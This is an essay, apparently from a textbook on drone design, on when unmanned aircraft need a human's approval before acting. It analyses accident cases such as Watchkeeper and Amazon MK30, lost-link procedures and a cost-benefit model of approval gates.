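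Such an error occurred at a light show over Durham, England, in March 2025. According to the AAIB, which investigates civil aviation accidents in Britain, 540 small drones were flying in an area about 50 metres across, with a further 60 metres kept clear all round. One drone climbed to 196 metres, outside its geofence, and its motors cut out automatically. It fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the cleared area. The operating company, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had led to incorrect position and altitude estimates.

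The cut-off ended the flight, but a fall from 196 metres takes at least six seconds, and the cleared area was too small to allow for how far the wind or the drone's remaining speed could carry it in that time. The cleared area needs an extra margin for drift after a cut-off.

To guard against bad data, designers can give the monitor a sensor that the main controller does not use, or compare several sensors and treat an outlier as suspect. They can also choose a fallback that does not need the suspect data. For example, an aircraft that has lost its position data cannot reliably fly home, but it may still be able to stay level and descend.

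### Lost link

When the data link fails, the aircraft relies on its stored plan and onboard software for decisions that would have gone to the operator. An aircraft that needed approval to leave its corridor while the link worked may now abandon its tasks, leave the corridor and choose where to land. It has more authority, although its sensors and software are no better than before.

The software must first establish that the link has failed. Control stations commonly send a short message at regular intervals, and the aircraft starts a timer when the messages stop. If the timer is too short, every brief dropout ends the mission. FlightGlobal reported that on a Watchkeeper flight in October 2014, one of the aircraft's data links dropped out four times and reconnected by itself. If the timer is too long, the aircraft flies on with nobody able to stop it. At 20 metres per second, it covers 600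 metres in 30 seconds. People can also cause the link to fail. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* attributes the crash of a $16.1 million aircraft in California in January 2023 to a pilot error that led to the loss of the connection.

If nobody can restore communication, Watchkeeper's lost-link procedure ends with a landing at an emergency recovery location. If the link fails during the approach, the aircraft normally abandons the landing and starts the lost-link procedure, but the crew can set an override beforehand so that it continues to land. The crew therefore choose in advance between the risk of a landing that nobody can stop and the risk of another circuit without a link.

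How much freedom the aircraft should have after losing its link is harder to settle. In the earlier headwind example, the flood aircraft kept to its planned wait and landed with less than its fuel reserve. If its software had been allowed to shorten the wait, the aircraft could have left at once and landed with 25 minutes of fuel. But air traffic controllers may have kept other aircraft away because they expected this one to circle for ten minutes. A flexible response copes better with a bad forecast but is harder for other people to plan around. A reasonable compromise is to let the aircraft deviate from the announced response only when following it would break a safety limit.

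Emergencies also raise a legal difficulty. US rules allow a pilot in command to break the regulations as far as an emergency requires, but Blanks and colleagues point out that the operating company does not have this power. Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot use it. If the engine then fails and the only flat field lies in closed airspace, the aircraft can go there only if somebody has allowed for it in advance. Blanks and colleagues suggest that regulators could approve such responses as procedures, but they leave open whether a pilot can decide to break a rule before the emergency happens.

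### Two Watchkeeper losses

Watchkeeper's crew cannot move its control surfaces directly. They send commands, and the onboard computer flies the aircraft, including the landing. During an approach, the computer also acts as a run-time monitor, checking for 20 conditions such as a wrong speed, a departure from the glide path or disagreement between altimeters. If it finds one, it breaks off the landing and climbs away. The crew can override many of these checks individually, or select Master Override, which suppresses all 20 and leaves only the crew's own abort command.

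The computer detects touchdown with an algorithm rather than a switch on the main wheels. Thales, the manufacturer, chose this method because it had seen such switches fail on an earlier aircraft and expected rough landing strips to damage them. When the laser altimeters read less than one metre, the computer starts checking for a combination of vertical acceleration and pitching motion that normally occurs when the main wheels hit the ground and the nose comes down. It then checks for a bounce before it registers the aircraft as on the ground.

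On 2 November 2015, Watchkeeper WK006 returned to Boscombe Down in fog, with visibility of about 200 metres. The Defence Safety Authority inquiry reconstructed the approaches from the aircraft's data. The ground radar that normally guides landings was out of order, so the aircraft used satellite navigation. Following their reference cards, the crew had already overridden a check that cloud tended to trigger falsely. Without that override, the aircraft would have broken off the first two approaches because it appeared to be too close to the ground.

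At the start of the first approach, more than 300 feet up, the laser altimeters measured the distance to the cloud just below the aircraft and read 0.53 and 0.85 metres. The computer began checking for a touchdown. When it did not complete a landing within 2.8 seconds, a timer ended the approach, which protected the aircraft from the false readings. The timer protected it again on the second approach, although by then the computer had sensed both a touchdown and a bounce.

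The crew had no clear explanation for this. Their screens displayed "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT", which indicated that a landing step had taken too long but not that the computer had mistaken cloud for the runway. After discussing it with the officer who had authorised the flight, they selected Master Override so that the aircraft would not abandon a third landing. The timer had no individual override, so Master Override was the only way to suppress it.

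On the third approach, the altimeters misread the cloud again, and turbulence or some other movement satisfied the touchdown test. The timer expired and had no effect. At 15:49:49.5, the computer registered the aircraft as on the ground when it was at a height of 325 feet. The computer did not correct this even after it rejected both altimeters as unreliable 36 seconds later. When the aircraft was about seven metres above the runway, the computer moved to the next step in the sequence and pushed the nose down for better steering. The aircraft hit the ground 35 degrees nose down at 15:50:48.

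The crew therefore had 58 seconds between the false landing and the impact, but less than two seconds after the nose-down command. Their abort command still worked, and any aborted landing resets the touchdown status, so sending it in the first 56 seconds would probably have saved the aircraft. But they had no reason to send it, and fog hid the aircraft from everyone on the ground. Besides the timeout message, the screen had briefly displayed "Air Jump", which meant that the computer had registered a touchdown and a bounce. To recognise the danger, they would have had to know the landing logic and notice that a bounce was impossible at that height.

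An earlier Watchkeeper, WK031, had crashed at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014 after a similar decision. The civilian crew selected Master Override because they worried that a wet runway would disrupt the laser altimeters. In turbulence, the computer registered a landing 10 to 15 feet above the runway and pushed the nose down, according to FlightGlobal's report on the military inquiry. The crew had almost no time to intervene. The system indicated that the aircraft had landed, and they learned of the crash from a radio call.

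The Army resumed flying Watchkeeper in March 2015, so the hazard was already known when WK006 crashed. After the crash, Air Marshal Dick Garwood, the head of the Defence Safety Authority, noted that operating with the flawed logic still carried "an undefined safety risk" (The Register, *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash*, 2016). Reports on two further losses in 2017 led his successor, Richard Felton, to criticise the manufacturer and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works" and for giving crews too complex a system, according to Janes.

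The crew switched off a safety system after it had twice stopped them from landing in fog, for a reason the display did not explain. Blaming them for this would be too simple, but the override mattered because the timer would probably have saved WK006 a third time.

### The MK30 accidents

Amazon's MK30 drone takes off, flies and lands without manual control. On 16 December 2024, one returning to its pad at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, cut power to all six propellers while 217 feet above the ground. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal reported that the lidar, which measures height with laser pulses, had given false readings and the software had registered a landing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the record reproduced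 in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

Accounts of the weather differ. The Claims Journal article, based on NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, describes light rain and an update that made the lidar more susceptible to it. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports, citing the NTSB's final report, that there was no rain in the area. Both articles report the false altitude.

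The MK30's predecessor had two metal switches underneath that closed on contact with the ground. Its software registered a landing only if two of three sensors agreed, so two open switches would have outvoted one faulty lidar. Amazon called it irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented the crashes, and said it had found other ways to replicate the switches. The objection is partly fair, since Thales had found that switches fail too. But on both Watchkeeper and the MK30, designers had removed a direct measurement of contact and relied on software that could go wrong if it received a false height.

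Neither account describes what the MK30's operators saw on their screens. That information would have made little difference in the last moments, because an object dropped from 217 feet reaches the ground in about 3.7 seconds, ignoring air resistance. Nobody could realistically have diagnosed the fault and restarted six motors in that time. However, someone could have used the four minutes available to keep the second drone from starting its landing sequence, if they had recognised that the first crash might happen again.

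A test at Pendleton on 21 February 2025 put collision avoidance and landing in conflict. Amazon staff wanted to test the MK30's "safe contingent landing", its fallback when it meets an unexpected obstacle or fault. They placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the drone, descended and struck the cart. It came to rest on the ground, made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

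The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) attributes the accident to the aircraft's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, but also lists "Aircraft control - Pilot" among its findings. The investigators did not record what the pilot could see or whether the pilot had time to stop the second climb. It was sensible for the aircraft to avoid the drone above it, but the manoeuvre also needed clear space below.

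Two MK30s in service hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. According to the NTSB's factual account, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), ground staff scanned the surroundings from rooftops at about 6:58 and found nothing in the way. The mobile crane had arrived at 5:30, but its crew did not raise it until between 7:30 and 8:00. The next scan was due around midday.

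At 9:49, the first drone was flying its planned route at about 200 feet. It continued east at that height until the recorded data stopped about 150 feet short of the crane, or a second and a half away at cruising speed. The data show no avoidance manoeuvre. The aircraft never reached the step in the cycle where it chooses a response, because it either did not detect the crane or did not treat it as a deviation in time.

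The other drone had finished its flight checks but was still at the delivery centre. It departed at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first collision, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). It followed a similar route and hit the crane while its operator was still examining the first strike. The NTSB's accounts do not show what Amazon's remote staff knew by then. No operator could have reacted in the last second and a half of either flight, but to keep the second drone on the ground, someone only needed to connect the first one's disappearance with the route they shared.

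## How an approval gate works

Before the flood aircraft could request approval for its detour to the roof, someone had to decide how long it would wait for an answer, what it would do while waiting, and whether a late approval would still count.

### The request

A gate needs a trigger, which is a condition the software can test. On the flood flight, the trigger was a detour that crossed the corridor boundary. A designer can also require approval for every action of a certain type, or base the trigger on the software's confidence in a detection. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a river-rescue system, DroneResponse, that uses confidence. When the vision software's confidence that it has found a victim exceeds a set threshold, the aircraft switches to tracking. If the operator has given the aircraft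 less autonomy, it must first wait for a person to confirm the sighting.

In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, the aircraft starts tracking immediately and requests confirmation at the same time. The operator sees a request whether or not the aircraft waits for an answer, but it is an approval gate only if the aircraft waits. If the threshold for sending a request is too high, the aircraft can fly past a real victim without alerting the operator.

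The proposal has to be specific enough for the operator to check and for the software to follow. "Investigate the roof" could mean one pass at 120 metres or twenty minutes of circling. A usable proposal gives the route, the height, the time at the roof, the predicted fuel at landing and anything the aircraft would have to give up. Designers also have to decide how many choices to combine in one request. The flood operator approved the detour first and received a separate request about skipping the fourth bridge. A single request covering both would have saved an exchange, but the operator could not have approved the detour while keeping the bridge.

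The operator has to receive the evidence in time to use it. Davis reports in *X-45A successfully releases inert weapon* that flights of the X-45A, an experimental unmanned combat aircraft, tested whether it could send a radar image to the ground operator within limits on time and bandwidth. A two-megabyte picture takes 16 seconds to send at one megabit per second, which is more than a quarter of a sixty-second window. Compressing it to a quarter of a megabyte cuts the time to two seconds, but may reduce the people on the roof to a few grey blocks.

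### The answers

If the operator can only approve or reject, they must either accept a nearly right proposal with its flaws or reject it entirely. Many gates therefore also need to let the operator change the proposal or ask for more evidence.

A changed proposal is a new plan, so the software has to check it again. If the operator moves a detour to avoid a village, for example, the fuel figure on the screen is no longer correct. The operator may also ask for more evidence. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a partly hidden object in the water, which a person might ask the aircraft to photograph from several heights and angles. This takes time, so the designer has to decide whether the countdown stops while the aircraft does it. The software also has to keep a rejection in force for a set time. Otherwise the camera may pick up the same people ten seconds later, and the aircraft will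 send the same request again.

Sometimes the most useful reply a person can give is to correct the facts the aircraft is using. In DroneResponse, an aircraft that has found a victim compares the rescue boat's arrival time with the time another aircraft would need to deliver a float. Someone on the boat who knows it will be late can correct the arrival time, and the software then repeats the comparison.

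The system also has to track which pilot's answer is valid. In a December 2004 test, a pilot in California handed control of an X-45A to a pilot in Seattle, nearly 900 miles away, and later took it back, according to Davis in *‘Line of Sight’ test brings out tactical side of X-45A*. If a request is pending during a handover, the receiving station should display it again from the start, with its evidence. Otherwise, the new pilot would take over a countdown already in progress without having seen the evidence.

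### Deadlines, defaults and expiry

A time limit should come from the flight. Suppose that when the flood aircraft sends its request, the roof is four kilometres to its left and the fourth bridge is 15 kilometres straight ahead. Suppose also that it still has the planned five minutes of spare fuel, which at 20 metres per second is enough for six kilometres. If it flies on for *x* kilometres while it waits, then goes to the roof and from there to the bridge, the detour adds

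x + √(x² + 4²) + √(15² + 4²) − 15 kilometres.

If the operator answers instantly, that distance is 4.5 kilometres. It grows to 5.9 kilometres after a minute and 6 kilometres after 64 seconds. If the operator approves any later, the aircraft will either miss the fourth bridge or use part of its landing reserve, regardless of what the screen showed when the request arrived.

The aircraft could circle while it waits, which would keep the proposal accurate except for the fuel it burns. A minute of circling burns 60 seconds of fuel whatever the operator decides. Flying on for that minute burns about 69 seconds of extra fuel if the operator approves the detour and none if the operator rejects it. Flying on therefore uses less fuel on average unless the operator approves more than about 87 per cent of detours.

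If the time limit passes without an answer, the aircraft follows a default. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the default is always an action, and its safety can depend on where the aircraft is. For example, circling near the third bridge is safe unless a rescue helicopter needs the same airspace.

Defaults can also change with the situation. Most small drones return to their launch point when the battery runs low. Agrawal and colleagues discussed a man-overboard case with the US Navy in which a drone that had found someone in the water would stay instead if no other aircraft or rescue unit was nearby. When its battery ran out, it would land on the water and serve as a beacon. A human could still order it to return to its launch point.

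An approval can also go out of date before the aircraft acts on it. In an X-45A bombing test in April 2004, the operator authorised the release, and the aircraft dropped an inert bomb once it had determined that it was within range. If a vehicle had driven up to the target in between, the operator's approval would not have taken it into account. Designers can handle this by attaching conditions to the approval, such as a time limit, a minimum fuel level or a requirement that the camera still detects what the operator saw. If any condition fails, the aircraft has to send a new request.

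Late answers cause a related problem. Suppose the operator presses "approve" for the detour just as the aircraft withdraws that request and proposes to skip the bridge instead. If the answer contains only the word "approve", the software may apply it to the wrong proposal. Numbering each request and repeating the number in the answer prevents this.

Finally, the system should keep a record. In the model that Agrawal and colleagues propose, each autonomous decision comes with a rationale that software can later turn into an explanation for people. To reconstruct the operator's decision, an investigator also needs a record of what the operator saw, when the request appeared, when the answer arrived, and who was on duty. The record should show whether the operator approved the request, did not object to it, or never received it on screen.

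### Four versions of one decision

The flood operator's gate worked by consent, meaning the system acted only if the operator approved. Designers could have set up the same decision in other ways, and the approaches differ most in what happens when nobody responds.

| Variant | Rule for the roof | Meaning of silence | If the link fails before an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Go only if the operator approves | No | Abort: drop the request and start the lost-link response |
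| Veto window | Go after 60 seconds unless the operator objects | Yes, provided the request reached the screen | Hold: stop the countdown, and abort if the link stays down |
| Advance approval | Go to any roof with people on it within five kilometres of the corridor, once, if the landing reserve stays intact | Nothing, because there is no request | Continue, unless the permission ends with the link |
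| Conditional approval | Go if the operator approves, but stay above 100 metres and leave the roof by 14:20 | No | Abort; if the operator has already approved, continue while the conditions hold |

The lost-link entries are sensible for this flight but are not fixed properties of the variants. An aircraft delivering a defibrillator might reasonably continue where the flood aircraft aborts.

Under consent, the aircraft needs the operator's approval before it acts, so an operator who is too busy to respond has the same effect as one who says no. If a second look at a roof needs approval and the operator doesn't respond, the aircraft continues to the fourth bridge on its route without taking that look.

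With a veto window, the aircraft proceeds unless the operator objects within a set time. However, an operator may fail to respond for reasons other than agreement, such as being on the telephone or having a frozen screen. If the link drops 20 seconds into a 60-second window, the operator has had only 20 seconds to object, and the aircraft cannot detect whether the operator was trying to do so. The control station should therefore confirm that it has displayed the request, and the countdown should run only while the link works. These measures protect against equipment faults but do not prove that anyone read the request.

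Like delegated limits, advance approval removes the wait, but the person never sees the actual case. An operator can withdraw the permission during the flight, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest doing so when the weather differs from the conditions the vision software was trained for. They also cite earlier research in which frequent changes of autonomy level reduced operators' situation awareness, so operators should probably adjust permissions rarely. Nobody can withdraw a permission after the link fails, so a permission that depends on someone watching the weather should end when the link fails.

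With conditional approval, the operator examines the actual case and limits what the aircraft may do afterwards. The aircraft must be able to measure each condition. "If it isn't too windy" needs a wind speed, and "as long as nobody is in danger" is too vague for the software to check. The approval must also cover what the aircraft does when a condition is no longer met. For example, if the link fails halfway to a roof and fuel then falls below the agreed level, the aircraft needs a stored route home from a place the original plan did not cover.

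The choice of variant depends heavily on how bad each kind of mistake would be and how well people perform under consent and veto.

### PACT

A single flight can use all four variants for different tasks, and the person in charge can choose among them. British defence researchers at Farnborough developed a scheme for this, Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), around 2000 in the Cognitive Cockpit project, which aimed to help fast-jet pilots. The pilot assigns one of PACT's six levels to each task, and the computer stays within it.

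| Level | Name | What the computer may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Under command | Nothing; the pilot does the task |
| 1 | At call | Advise when the pilot asks |
| 2 | Advisory | Advise without being asked |
| 3 | In support | Propose an action and perform it if the pilot authorises it |
| 4 | Direct support | Perform the action unless the pilot revokes it |
| 5 | Automatic | Perform the task while the pilot monitors and can interrupt |

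The names come from military terms for how one unit supports another, so pilots already had some idea what they meant. Level 3 is consent and level 4 is exception. Pilots can set the levels when they plan the mission, change them in the air, or agree to rules that change them automatically. For example, a pilot might put route changes at level 3 and decoy flares at level 4. The pilot might also agree to a rule that raises flares to level 5 once a missile is in the air, which approves a class of actions in advance.

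Under PACT, the computer cannot take over a task that the pilot has kept, which spares the pilot some surprises. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* describes a related scheme with the same aim. Users make "working agreements" that set lower and upper bounds on automation in advance, and the machine may adapt between them. This is more flexible than a fixed level, but the user has to keep track of the current level.

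The researchers designed PACT for a pilot who sits in the aircraft and doesn't depend on a data link. On an unmanned aircraft, nobody can authorise a level 3 task after the link fails, so each such task needs a second setting for that case. Landing has to rise to level 5, whereas the aircraft should probably skip the detour to the roof.

### Seventeen questions for designers

Agrawal and colleagues approach the problem from software engineering. They wrote 17 questions for designers to ask firefighters and other users before building a system, so that each point of human involvement becomes a written requirement.

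- Two questions ask what people and aircraft need to know about the mission, and when and how they will share it.
- Four concern feedback and commands: when a person should intervene, what triggers this, what information the person provides, and how the aircraft responds.
- Four concern explanations: which situations call for one, why, what it should contain, and when a person might override the decision after reading it.
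- Seven concern autonomy. They ask where the aircraft makes its own decisions, what information it needs, what it may decide in normal conditions, which constraints come from safety, ethics, law or trust, how to raise or lower its autonomy, whether a person or a fixed rule should do so, and what extra support people need after a change.

In one of their examples, an aircraft is tracking a victim when its battery runs low. By default, the other aircraft choose a replacement among themselves. When the designers asked when a person should intervene, they learned that rescuers wanted the right to choose a different aircraft, which required a new command. They also asked how the aircraft should respond, and established that the chosen aircraft must take over the tracking and the first must stop looking for a replacement. Without these questions, the team might have discovered during a rescue that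 two aircraft had accepted the same job.

None of the list's 17 questions explicitly covers how long the aircraft should wait for approval, how to treat a lack of response, what happens to a pending request if the link is lost, or when an approval expires. A designer could answer every question and still build a gate that treats a lost link as permission. The method has also had little testing. Agrawal and colleagues drew it from five uses that their own group had mostly developed, then applied it to a sixth, structural fires, using notes from earlier sessions with firefighters. They had not yet built the resulting designs into working aircraft.

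### The X-45A flights

Boeing built two X-45As for the US armed services and DARPA, the defence department's research agency, to test whether unmanned aircraft could attack air defences. Several of their flights had approval gates, which did not always cover the same decisions.

On 28 October 2004, an X-45A encountered a simulated "pop-up" threat, one that was not in its plan. According to Boeing (2004), the aircraft worked out a new route, sent it to the operator and flew it after the operator consented to the change. In June 2005, Boeing (2005) described a later flight in which the aircraft made its own flight plan to stay out of range of simulated missile sites, "always managed by the pilot-operator". It is unclear from that phrase whether the operator had to approve the new route.

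The Air Force Flight Test Center's *X-45A Joint Unmanned Combat Aerial System Performed Weapons Release Test* describes a flight on 4 February 2005 in which two aircraft on patrol received an alert about a target. The aircraft determined which of them had the better position, fuel load and notional weapons for the attack. One changed course, and the pilot on the ground consented to an attack on a simulated anti-aircraft site. A second, disguised threat then appeared, and the other aircraft destroyed it, also in simulation.

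The final demonstration, on 10 August 2005, was more complicated. Boeing (2005) reports that the two aircraft calculated the best route through an area of 30 by 60 miles, and the pilot approved it before they entered. Inside, they evaded a pop-up threat, then chose which of them would attack the higher-priority target based on position, weapons and fuel. The pilot authorised the simulated attack. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS* identifies that target as the newly discovered missile site, but Boeing's wording could also refer to one of the mission's other targets, the radars that people had identified beforehand.

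| Decision on 10 August | Who or what made the choice | Operator's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of mission and pre-identified targets | People, before the attack run | None reported during the flight |
| Route through the area | Aircraft | Approved it before entry |
| Evading the new threat | Aircraft | No approval reported |
| Which aircraft should attack | Aircraft | No separate approval reported |
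| Attack on the higher-priority target | Aircraft prepared it | Authorised it |
| Attack on the second target | Not reported | Not reported |

The software had already narrowed the decision to one aircraft and one target before the pilot authorised the attack. The pilot could refuse, but would have had to compare positions, weapons and fuel themselves to judge whether the other aircraft was a better choice. An aircraft flying at about 495 miles an hour, the speed Davis reports from the 2004 tests, crosses the 60-mile length of the area in just over seven minutes.

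The operator had some influence over the earlier choices. Parsch (2005), in *Boeing X-45 / X-46*, writes that the last mission included replanning after the operator changed the target priorities, so the operator could alter the ranking and not just accept it. DARPA's announcement, reposted by DefenceTalk, lists "determining which targets were off-limits" among the tasks completed, but does not make clear whether software or a person did this. This matters because the operator never receives a request for a target that software wrongly rules out, and a request for one it wrongly leaves in may look like any other.

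StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2005), a press account from two days after the flight, instead says that a pilot on the ground monitored the operation and could have interrupted it at any time, which would be management by exception. But Boeing's release from the day of the flight says that the pilot authorised the attack, and the National Museum says that the operator checked the software's plan before the aircraft attacked. The Flight Test Center describes the same consent step in February. On this evidence, the attack on the higher-priority target required consent, while StrategyPage's description may well fit the take-off, the evasion and the landing.

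A short summary could easily leave out the approval gate. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *Boeing X-45A UCAVs Flew Simulated Combat Missions* (2021) reports that on the February flight the aircraft identified two threats, planned their attacks and destroyed them, without mentioning consent at that point. It adds only later that pilots on the ground make the higher-level decisions. DARPA had written of a future in which one operator would monitor at least four such aircraft.

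Neither Boeing nor the Flight Test Center says whether the pilot separately authorised the second attack in either exercise. The pilot may have given a second consent that neither reported, or the first may have covered both targets, making it an advance approval. The times and contents of the requests in the flight records would show which happened.

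## Why some decisions get an approval gate

In the X-45A's final demonstration, the pilot approved a route and authorised an attack, but no account mentions anyone approving the evasion of the new threat. A decision may get a gate for five main reasons: the action cannot be undone, the machine may misjudge the situation, the operator has information the machine lacks, someone must answer for the outcome, or the system is new and nobody knows its error rate. None of these is enough alone, because every gate takes time and attention, depends on the data link and gives the operator a chance to reject a good proposal.

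### Reasons for a gate

An operator who is notified of a detour can still reverse it, but a notification that the aircraft has cut its motors in the air comes too late. A mistake is more serious when it can't be undone, but that doesn't make the operator better at spotting it. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, because someone in the water may drown while an aircraft carrying a float waits for permission to drop it.

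The risk that the machine has misjudged the situation justifies a gate only if the operator can see the error. The crew of Watchkeeper WK006, for example, could not tell from their screens that the computer had mistaken cloud for the runway. Rain that causes errors in the vision software also blurs the operator's picture. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses how automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The usual approach to automation left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. A gate that applies only to unusual cases does the same, so the operator gets the hardest decisions and little practice on easy ones.

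A better reason for an approval gate is that the operator has information the aircraft lacks, such as a radio message that a rescue helicopter is on its way. Even then, it may be simpler to give the aircraft that information. If the operator can mark the helicopter's airspace as closed, the aircraft can apply the closure to every later decision without needing approval. A gate is more useful when the information arrives late or is hard to turn into a rule.

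Breaking a rule in an emergency is one decision that could need human approval. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends changes to the law, considered such decisions in its review of the rules for aircraft without a pilot on board. Its first consultation, *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), asked whether highly automated aircraft should have the same freedom as a pilot to break rules in an emergency or should follow a comprehensive set of predetermined rules. A third option is to require a remote pilot's approval when there is time to get it. However, the final report, *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), says that remote pilots will not have the situation awareness of a pilot on board.

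A gate on a new system limits the damage while people learn, over many flights, how often the system's proposals are wrong. If a system makes *n* proposals without an error, the 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3/*n*, so 150 correct proposals are consistent with an error rate of 2 per cent. Lowering the limit to 0.2 per cent takes 1,500. Someone also has to check afterwards whether each proposal was right, because the operator's approval does not prove it. A software update can change the error rate, as the MK30 crashes suggest, so the count should start again after each update. A gate that exists because the system is new should have a review date, or people will probably keep it out of habit.

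### What a gate costs

How much a delay matters depends on the flight. For the flood aircraft, each minute of waiting before an approved detour used about 69 seconds' worth of fuel, while any wait is too long for an aircraft about to hit a crane. Approval requests also divide the operator's attention. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) models this with a fixed penalty for each case the automation refers to a person, and an expected error rate that depends on how many cases the person has to handle. An extra gate can therefore make the existing gates less reliable.

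Wrongly rejecting a protective action that the machine proposes may do far more harm than wrongly approving it, but wrong rejections are easy to overlook because doing nothing seems safe. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts a similar mistake at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. Misled by their instruments, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the safety system had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted. The operators were overriding an automatic action rather than answering a request, but an operator at an approval gate can make the same mistake.

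### When a gate pays

Suppose a proposal has a chance *p* of being wrong. A right action brings a benefit *B* and a wrong one causes a loss *L*. If the aircraft acts without asking, the average result is

(1 − p)·B − p·L.

With a gate, the operator stops a share *d* of the wrong proposals, which is the detection rate, and also rejects a share *f* of the right ones. Each request costs *c* in delay. The average result is then

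(1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − d)·L − c.

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the gate pays when

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·B + c.

The left side is the loss that the operator prevents. The right side is the benefit lost through wrong rejections, plus the delay.

For example, the flood aircraft might propose to fly low over the roof, where a mistake could destroy the aircraft, or to skip the fourth bridge, where a mistake would require another flight. Let one unit be £100, and take *p* = 0.02, *d* = 0.7, *f* = 0.05, *B* = 10 and *c* = 1 for both decisions. The gate then costs 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 + 1 = 1.49. If the low pass has *L* = 1,000, the gate prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 14, so it is worth having. If skipping the bridge has *L* = 20, the gate prevents an average loss of only 0.28, so the aircraft should act without asking.

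For the low pass, whether the gate helps depends on *d*, the fraction of wrong proposals the operator catches. The gate breaks even when 20*d* = 1.49, so it helps only if *d* is above about 0.075. With an operator who catches one wrong proposal in twenty (*d* = 0.05), the gate is slightly worse than no gate, even though an aircraft is at stake.

The condition compares a gate only with letting the aircraft act alone, but a designer can also forbid the action. An operator above 7.5 per cent may therefore still not be good enough.

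| Arrangement | Low pass (*L* = 1,000) | Skipping the bridge (*L* = 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft acts without asking | −10.2 | 9.4 |
| Aircraft asks first | 2.31 | 8.19 |
| Aircraft never takes the action | 0 | 0 |

Without a gate, the low pass loses money on average, so the gate improves on unsupervised flight once the operator stops more than 7.5 per cent of the wrong proposals (*d* = 0.075). It improves on a ban only if the operator stops more than about 58 per cent. If *d* is between these two values, keeping the aircraft away from the roof is better than using the gate.

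The condition also leaves out the further loss that stopping a wrong action often causes. Rejecting a landing may mean another approach, and rejecting a field after an engine failure leaves the aircraft with the next best one. If this loss is *s*, the left side becomes *p·d·*(*L − s*). With *s* = 300, the gain on the low pass falls from 14 to 9.8. If the alternative is nearly as bad as the proposed action, the gate provides almost no benefit, however alert the operator is.

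Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) reached similar conditions in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. They used the probability of a failure, the chances of misses and false alarms, and the severity of each error to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They also discussed criteria other than the average result. For instance, an organisation with only one aircraft may reasonably care more about losing it than its price implies.

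*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which deals with software that reads financial documents, finds that human review of a field is worthwhile when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c/L*, where *q* is the chance that the software is right and *r* is the chance of an error remaining after review. If *r* = *p*(1 − *d*), this is the condition above without the term for wrong rejections. So no single confidence threshold suits every decision. With the figures used here, the aircraft should ask about a low pass if its confidence is below 99.8 per cent, and about skipping the bridge if its confidence is below about 90 per cent.

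Those percentages have to be the chance that the whole decision is right. Vision software may be right 95 per cent of the time when it reports a person on a roof, but the low pass can still be the wrong decision if a power line is in the way.

### How the inputs affect one another

The detection rate means little without the rate of wrong rejections. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) holds the false-alarm rate fixed in its model because a checker who rejected everything would otherwise catch every error. An operator who did this (*d* = 1 and *f* = 1) would satisfy the condition for the low pass, with a gain of 20 against a loss of 10.8, even though the gate would then block every low pass and add a delay.

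Operators can trade one kind of error for the other by changing how much evidence they require before rejecting a proposal. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows that a person's best threshold depends on what the machine has concluded and how reliable the machine is. In the present example, the operator should reject a proposal if, after looking at the evidence, the chance that it is wrong is above *B*/(*B* + *L*). For the bridge, that threshold is one in three, so only strong evidence should overturn a proposal that starts with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. For the low pass, it is about 1 per cent, so the operator should refuse unless the evidence is reassuring. A request screen could show whether the operator should approve or refuse by default.

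Some models leave out human error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes a perfect reviewer who costs one unit per case. With *d* = 1 and *f* = 0, a gate is worthwhile whenever *L* is above 50. With the less capable operator in the example, *L* has to exceed 106. A designer who assumed a perfect reviewer would add gates to all decisions with *L* between 50 and 106, and with that operator each gate would produce a net loss.

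Adding one approval gate can make another less effective by increasing the operator's workload. Suppose the designer also puts a gate on skipping bridges, and the extra requests lower the operator's detection rate on low passes from 0.7 to 0.6. Even without this effect, the bridge gate loses 1.21 units per request (1.49 − 0.28). Each low-pass request now also prevents 2 fewer units of loss, although the low-pass gate itself hasn't changed.

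When the link fails under management by consent, the aircraft drops the proposal whether it was right or wrong. If this happens to one request in ten, *d* rises from 0.7 to 0.73, but *f* nearly triples, from 0.05 to 0.145. With a veto window whose countdown keeps running during the failure, silence counts as approval and *d* falls to 0.63. Consent therefore suits decisions where a wrong action is much worse than a missed opportunity, especially when the link is unreliable.

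### Who answers for the decision

The condition does not include the need for someone to be accountable for the outcome. Naming an approver does not improve the machine's proposals, and it helps the operator catch errors only if it changes how people work.

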